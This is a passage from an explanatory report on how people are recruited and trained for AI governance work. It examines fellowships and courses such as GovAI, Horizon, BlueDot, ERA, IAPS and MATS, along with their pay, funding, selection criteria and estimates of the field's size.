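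Lennart Heim's career shows what the programme could do at its best. He arrived on a winter fellowship with limited experience, became a visiting scholar and then a staff researcher, and within about two years was a leading expert on governing AI through control over computing power. He then left to lead a team at RAND. He benefited from joining while the field was small. Someone with limited experience would find it much harder to stand out among 18,000 applications.

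### Horizon and the route into Washington

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows attracted press attention in 2023, has placed people in full-time policy jobs since 2022. By January 2026 it had placed more than 80, mostly in AI and biotechnology policy, and was training another 35, its largest group so far, according to its document *Senior Program Associate*. TechCongress, an older programme that places technologists in Congress, took 15 fellows in 2026, according to its announcement *Where They're Serving*.

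Horizon gives its fellows ten weeks of part-time training online. They then look for a congressional office, federal agency or think tank that will take them, and Horizon pays for them to work there for a year or two. Applicants need a demonstrated interest in new technology but no policy experience, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, and the programme is open to American citizens and green card holders. Grantable, a grants database, lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus money for health care and moving costs. An engineer in their thirties with a family could live on that more easily than on a three-month stipend.

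Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, for its article *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, that fellows and their hosts decide what the fellows work on. Its examples included digital infrastructure in Africa, Russian biotechnology and checking AI tools for fairness, all subjects far removed from human extinction. If these examples are typical, Horizon has less control over its fellows' work than some critics feared, though it still decides who gets the chance to be hired.

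In April 2025 the Horizon Institute for Public Service launched the Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme for people at any stage of their career who want to move into AI policy. Its second group had 45 participants, and Horizon can give each participant a grant of up to $100,000. Horizon had approved 15 of these grants by early 2026 and wanted to train 100 to 150 people a year, according to its *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. Grants of this size could allow people without savings to afford a long period of retraining.

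### Courses and fellowships elsewhere

BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, runs the courses that EA Cambridge started. It says it has trained over 5,000 people and raised $35 million. Its courses are free and online, and participants discuss the readings in groups of about eight. The governance course takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. BlueDot recommends that participants first take its introductory course on AI strategy, which is open to people of any background.

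The 5,000 include people who studied technical AI safety or pandemic prevention, so the total does not show how many studied governance. Finishing a course is also very different from getting a job, and BlueDot's estimate for its 2022 technical course suggested that the course had changed few careers. The courses may matter more as an easy way for lawyers or civil servants to find out whether they are interested.

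ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, also began in 2022 and has supported more than 200 people. Fellows choose a research problem and work on it with a mentor. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers. Four went to GovAI, three to the UK AI Security Institute, two each to RAND and the Institute for Law & AI, and one to Coefficient Giving. ERA presumably chose its more successful alumni for this list, so it is weak evidence about the other 170 or so.

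People now often move from one programme to the next. Claire Dennis took a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, joined ERA in 2023, became a visiting scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Calvin Duff spent ten years in the British Foreign Office, including a period as vice consul in Hong Kong, and learned Cantonese. He completed a GovAI fellowship and then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. His experience is close to what Flynn asked for in 2017. But he still took two short fellowships in a row, which suggests that the field has become better at attracting experts than at giving them permanent jobs.

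The IAPS fellowship pays $15,000 for three months, or $22,000 for senior fellows, and lets fellows work remotely. Rutgers University advertised this fellowship to its students, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) advertised Horizon's. Both are public universities outside the small group of elite universities from which the movement had drawn so many members. Effective altruism's website also listed the Horizon fellowship, so the older channels were still in use.

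Imperial College London's AI policy fellowship instead teaches people who already work in public life. Twenty civil servants took part in 2025, each developing a project with help from the university's academics, according to Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* (2025). One of the 2026 fellows, Sarah Davies, is a senior House of Commons official who manages around 500 staff. Fellows can use what they learn without becoming AI governance researchers or joining any community. This kind of programme can't supply an institute with new staff, but it probably reaches people who know more about government than those in any of the research fellowships.

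### Hiring by governments and AI companies

The UK AI Security Institute has become one of the main employers of people from these programmes. GovAI lent it staff and worked with it on "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. A researcher could therefore get to know the institute's staff before applying for a job there. This is common in policy work, but it gives people already in the network an advantage, even when a government department advertises every post and follows strict rules on fair recruitment.

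AI companies have also hired from GovAI, including some of its most experienced managers. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent GovAI, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had turned the fellowship from an informal group of four into a large programme, later joined Anthropic.

This raises a problem that hardly existed in 2018. GovAI advises companies on their own safety policies and studies how governments should regulate those companies, and some of its fellows will want to work at them. A junior researcher who hopes for a job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may hesitate to write a harsh paper about that company, even if GovAI takes no company money. A reader who commented on Garfinkel's report for 2021 quoted GovAI's policy at the time of refusing such money. There is no evidence that anyone has softened a paper for this reason,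 and staff who move to companies may also make those companies more careful.

### How large the field had become by 2025

In September 2025 one analyst estimated that non-technical AI safety, which includes governance, policy and public campaigning, had about 500 full-time equivalent workers, up from an estimated 100 in 2022. The analyst's estimates for technical AI safety also rose, from about 300 to 600. To get these figures, the analyst searched for relevant organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on the subject.

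The 2025 list has 45 organisations with 489 staff on the non-technical side. The types of employer on it show how far the field had moved beyond its first institutes.

| Employer | Estimated staff, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, CSET and the two Cambridge centres | 88 | 18% |
| UK, EU and US government AI bodies | 85 | 17% |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 20 | 4% |
| All others | 296 | 61% |

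The largest single employer on the list was the EU AI Office, with about 50 people, followed by GovAI with 40.

The fivefold growth since 2022 is probably an exaggeration. Organisations that already existed by the end of 2022 account for 294 of the 489 staff. If they had been as large in 2022 as in 2025, the field would have grown by only about two-thirds. But some were smaller in 2022. GovAI, for example, doubled its staff between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The true growth therefore probably lies between these two figures. Much of the exaggeration may come from including more organisations in the second count.

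The total could also be too high or too low. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre commented that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI. But the list leaves out RAND, IAPS, the Institute for Law & AI and Anthropic's policy team, all of which employ people who work on the subject. Another commenter noted that it also misses academics who work on AI risks without belonging to an AI safety organisation. Their omission is especially relevant here because people outside the network are the easiest for this kind of count to miss and the most likely to differ from its members.

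### Who still pays

Most of the training programmes that lead to jobs at government bodies and AI companies still depend on the donors who paid for the early institutes, although the salaries for those jobs do not. Open Philanthropy was GovAI's largest funder up to 2024, when GovAI expected a new grant from it to cover most of the next two years' costs. GovAI wanted a wider range of donors and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024, then announced the same plan for 2025. Its named donors in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all of which have long supported work on existential risk.

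Horizon depended heavily on the same money in its early years. Grantable lists the $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and only $140,000 in other named grants that year. Another $6.5 million came in 2022 through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many individual donors, so the original source is unclear. Horizon has also passed money on to older fellowships. Cause IQ, which compiles non-profits' accounts, lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A programme with no roots in effective altruism may therefore receive some of the movement's money through Horizon.

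ERA seems to be the successor to the Cambridge fellowship that Open Philanthropy began funding in 2022. BlueDot grew out of an effective altruism group but now recruits far more widely. Imperial's fellowship is the clearest exception among the training programmes, since the university runs it and its academics act as mentors.

GovAI's board also includes people from the old network. When GovAI became independent in 2024, it chose Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as new directors from dozens of candidates. They joined Toby Ord, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had been advisers since 2021. Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ord and Toner had all worked at or with the early institutes. They know the subject well, and Ding has been more willing than most to challenge common beliefs about an AI race. But nobody on the board came to GovAI through the wider recruitment in the years after ChatGPT's release.

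## What employers ask for now, and who gets in

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowship in 2025, but a larger pool does not guarantee a different kind of fellow, because selectors may still look for the same qualities and applicants may still come from the same places. Job adverts give some evidence of what employers want, and fellows' biographies of whom they choose.

### Adverts from 2019 and 2020 compared with 2026

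The early adverts were broader than the critics' account suggests. In October 2020, when GovAI was still at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (2020) sought governance researchers from ten disciplines, including political science, law, sociology and philosophy. It also wanted people with policymaking experience, and its advert did not mention effective altruism. It had used the same list of disciplines in 2019.

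The scholars programme at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was closer to the movement. FHI's advert *Senior Research Scholar*, which its timetable suggests is from early 2019, lists the Centre for Effective Altruism first among the organisations FHI worked with. FHI says the scholars also shared an office with the Centre. The nearest equivalent today is the one-year post described in GovAI's *Research Scholar*.

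| | FHI and GovAI at Oxford, 2019–2020 | GovAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Education | First degree for junior researchers, doctorate for senior fellows; master's in a "technical field" for senior scholars | No requirement, though most strong candidates have a graduate degree or relevant experience |
| Effective altruism | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Shared aims | "Interest in impact-driven research" (senior scholars) | "Strong interest in positively shaping the lasting impacts of AI" |
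| Tests | Research proposal and trial tasks | Abstract reasoning test and paid work test |
| References | Two academic referees (researchers) | Reference checks, with no mention of academics |
| Pay | £32,236 to £36,609 (senior scholars) | Typically £75,000 to £95,000 in London |
| Contract | Two years (senior scholars) | One year, not renewable |
| Visas | Support available (senior scholars) | Britain; the United States only in exceptional cases |

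Pay has changed most. GovAI offers scholars more than twice what FHI offered in 2019, a rise well ahead of inflation, so a lawyer with a family could accept the job much more easily. The shorter contract makes it harder to accept. GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2025) offered visa sponsorship in both countries, but that support has since narrowed. Because GovAI prefers people who work on American policy to live in or near Washington, the change makes it harder for foreigners to do that work.

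In mid-2025, GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026* still listed history, sociology, philosophy and law as useful subjects. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* replaced all four with biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management. Flynn had already asked for knowledge of China in 2017. GovAI stressed that other expertise was welcome, and such lists are a poor guide to who gets in. For example, the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* did not list law among the disciplines for FHI's doctoral scholarships, but some of the students FHI funded were lawyers.

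GovAI has gradually dropped the vocabulary of longtermism. In *Applications open GovAI Summer Fellowship 2023*, a notice on the EA Forum, it sought people who wanted to study or shape the "long-term implications of advanced AI", and GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* used the same phrase. By mid-2025 the wording had become "lasting implications", and in 2026 GovAI wanted people who would help decision-makers navigate the transition to advanced AI. Someone worried about jobs or cyberattacks could now apply without feeling that they had to care about the distant future. But applicants for the scholar post must still explain convincingly how it would help them "have a large impact", which regular readers of 80,000 Hours have probably practised doing.

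Applicants for GovAI's fellowship now take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes and then a paid work test, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Both resemble the short exercise that a reader of Flynn's post suggested in 2017. They should help outsiders more, because someone without connections in the field can do well on them, but applicants must get through the written application first.

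Personal contacts still matter. In its advert for scholars, GovAI calls recommendations from its network "one of our best routes to strong candidates" and promises to encourage applications from anyone recommended. GovAI does not say that these candidates can skip a stage of the selection process, but a capable person whom nobody in the network knows won't get that encouragement.

### A recent group of fellows

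GovAI lists its current staff by name and role but not by degree, so the earlier count of its researchers can't be repeated for 2026. The best substitute is the biographies IAPS published for its 28 policy fellows of 2026. The comparison is rough because IAPS is a different employer and fellows are not permanent staff.

| Subject of highest degree, or degree in progress | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Computing, engineering or science | 9 |
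| Politics, international relations or public policy | 4 |
| Law | 3 |
| Philosophy | 2 |
| Economics | 0 |
| Mixed or other | 3 |
| Not stated | 7 |

People with philosophy or economics degrees are a small minority at IAPS, as they were among the five early GovAI researchers whose degrees are known. Most of those five had done doctoral work on politics, whereas the largest group at IAPS has a technical background. Including the staff whose degrees are unknown could change this comparison, because most of them are experienced officials.

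The fellows' careers differ more clearly from those of the early researchers, and their experience is much closer to what critics wanted. Nine of the ten senior fellows have worked in government, the armed forces, elected office or an international organisation. Yvette Bourcicot co-wrote the Pentagon's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and negotiated weapons policy at the United Nations. Gabriela Ramos led UNESCO's work on an AI ethics agreement that 194 countries adopted. The tenth, Robert Greer, is a professor who studies public administration, a subject that GovAI's early political scientists hardly covered.

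The other 18 fellows look more like the field's early members. Ten were still students, three of them apparently undergraduates. No biography mentions effective altruism, but that is weak evidence about anyone's beliefs, especially since FTX's collapse made the connection awkward. At least seven of the 28 had already taken part in another AI safety or governance programme or a student AI group. Applicants no longer have to enter through the effective altruism movement, though many still come from a network of related programmes.

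GovAI also recruits from among its former scholars, and in 2025 it offered three of them longer-term research posts. Its selection has nonetheless become more professional. It had six staff working on talent and hiring in 2026, compared with five full-time researchers in total in 2018.

Political scientists may still be scarce in the wider field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in its *Call for Applications* (2026) that political scientists and other social scientists "remain largely absent" from policy conversations about AI. It gave no count, and it had a reason to emphasise the gap because it was advertising a programme to train 15 to 20 of them. But it would be odd to start such a programme if political scientists were already plentiful.

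### Too many researchers?

Some complaints are about the jobs that training programmes prepare people for. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) argued that the field trains people for research although its leaders say other roles are harder to fill. After finishing a selective programme for school-age students, Clay spent six months applying for fellowships without success. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships in technical safety and governance, Clay knew of only three for people who did not want to be researchers, and each accepted at most 2 per cent of applicants.

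Clay's main evidence was a survey of 25 effective altruism leaders, who most wanted recruits skilled in leadership, government and policy, and media. Someone who would excel at work that needs these skills may be only a good researcher, and so never get a fellowship. Without one, Clay thought, they would also struggle to show an employer that they shared its goals. A manager with a business degree and years at a technology company could therefore lose a management job to a MATS-trained researcher.

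An experienced recruiter replied that this might be the right choice, because they could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a professional manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. The recruiter also said it was easy to show commitment to a team's mission, and had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's imaginary candidates. But two or three of those four might have been rejected if the person reading their applications had not recognised what made them stand out. Everyone in the field knows what a MATS fellowship means, but it takes a well-informed reader to see the value of a less familiar achievement.

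The recruiter's argument is weaker for governance, because it is probably easier to teach a civil servant how AI models work than to give a young researcher ten years' experience in a ministry. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question and was only moderately confident, but the applied track that GovAI added in 2026 supports part of the argument.

Experienced newcomers describe a different obstacle. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one participant had heard from several people moving into the field that others considered them "too rigid and rule-bound". The participant also thought employers favoured start-up experience over similar skills gained elsewhere. If this is common, it would particularly hurt lawyers and officials, whose work requires them to follow rules. These reports are second-hand and don't identify any employers.

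### Access for Black researchers, and blind review

An open letter to a friend in the movement makes a similar complaint about race. The writer blames the scarcity of Black researchers on limited access rather than prejudice or lack of interest. Funders rely on introductions from people they trust, and fellowships ask for experience in a field that has hardly recruited from historically Black colleges and universities. Employers then look for "culture fit", which the writer takes to mean knowing certain forum threads and thought experiments.

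The letter contains no figures. Its writer suggests looking at the last ten groups of fellows to see who is missing, which would be a good test if programmes published the data. One of the 28 IAPS fellows, Michael Endrias, is studying law at Howard, a historically Black university, so the route exists, but one example doesn't show how hard it is to find.

GovAI's adverts now define "team fit" as openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty and a serious interest in a career in AI governance. None of these requires knowledge of a forum, but forum users have their own way of expressing uncertainty, often with explicit probabilities, and a selector could easily mistake that style for honesty. A written definition at least gives rejected applicants something to challenge.

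Reviewing applications centrally and partly blind, as MATS began doing in 2026, could reduce the advantage of knowing a selector. For its main technical track, MATS scored applicants on research skills (50 per cent), technical ability (35 per cent) and soft skills (15 per cent). About 600 applicants then reached the final stage, where they applied to particular mentors for about 120 places.

This system is more consistent, but it can also favour insiders. MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 1 if their experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. On a ten-point scale, someone with a perfect research record in a distant field would get 6 for research and lose two points from their total. The formula may suit a short technical project, but a governance programme that copied it would penalise the outsiders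 it most needs. MATS does not say that it uses the formula for policy applicants.

The results so far don't resolve the complaint about race, because MATS had too few applicants in most racial groups, and too much missing data in one round, to tell whether the new process changed their chances.

### What professionalization may cost

Professionalization is the shift from recruiting through a movement to open hiring, defined roles, paid training and experience requirements. It could make the field depend more on credentials, although GovAI has loosened its formal degree requirements. A previous fellowship is now more often the credential that matters. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes fellowships as apparently the default way for researchers to enter the field, and notes that little is known about where most participants in technical programmes end up. Flynn got into FHI through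 a three-week office job. An equally unusual candidate would have a fairer chance of being considered today, but might have less chance to learn the work by being around the people doing it.

Employers also ask applicants to study a narrower range of questions than before. In 2019 FHI invited applicants to study which computations are conscious and how surveillance might prevent existential risks. A recruiting message reproduced in *FHI Research Scholars Programme* included the question of what humanity might achieve over millions of years. GovAI's adverts of 2019 and 2020 were more practical, but one of their four research areas was "ideal governance", meaning the norms and institutions people would ideally create for the transition to advanced AI. The 2026 advert for scholars no longer has that heading and covers risk management, threat modelling, economics, geopolitics, public policy and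 technical governance.

In return, the field has gained research that officials can use straight away. Critics had long complained that the early work was too abstract. In 2025 GovAI researchers found little difference between the cost of building a data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. In a randomised trial, they and their colleagues found that AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 per cent on most of the legal tasks they tested. GovAI still lets scholars and research fellows propose other subjects. But if everyone answers the questions that officials already have, fewer people will notice the ones officials have not thought of. For example, there are still hardly any training programmes on how AI might help someone stage a coup, or on whether AI systems could have interests of their own.

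Better pay and a clearer career could also attract people who care less about the mission. Some effective altruists argue that the movement's members do unusually valuable work because they look for important problems that others neglect and make personal sacrifices. They point to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who was willing to give up much of his family's wealth to speak freely about the company. They admit that many of their other examples are private, so outsiders can't check whether such sacrifices are typical. Low pay is also a poor test of commitment, because it excludes committed people who can't afford to take the job. A diplomat who gives up a secure post for a three-month fellowship, for example, shows at least as much commitment as a graduate who reads the community's blogs.

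### AI safety groups on campus

At some universities, student AI safety groups are replacing the effective altruism groups that used to introduce students to the subject. A student can now join because they find AI interesting or frightening, without first hearing the case for longtermism or comparing AI with malaria and factory farming. This should make young applicants' moral views more varied.

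Governance employers that recruit heavily from AI safety groups could end up with fewer utilitarians, but also fewer women and fewer people who have studied politics. Such groups are likely to attract many computer science students, and technical AI safety has been much more male than effective altruism.

Much will depend on what the student groups teach and where they are. Rocio Perales Valdes and Maximus Rafla, both 2026 IAPS fellows, are at public universities. Perales Valdes leads policy work for a student AI group at Georgia Tech and has researched deepfake laws, and Rafla studies computer science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. In 2020, by contrast, the student groups that people working on long-term risks credited most were at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard. But Rafla had already worked with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub,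 so at least some of the training still seems to happen around the same few universities.
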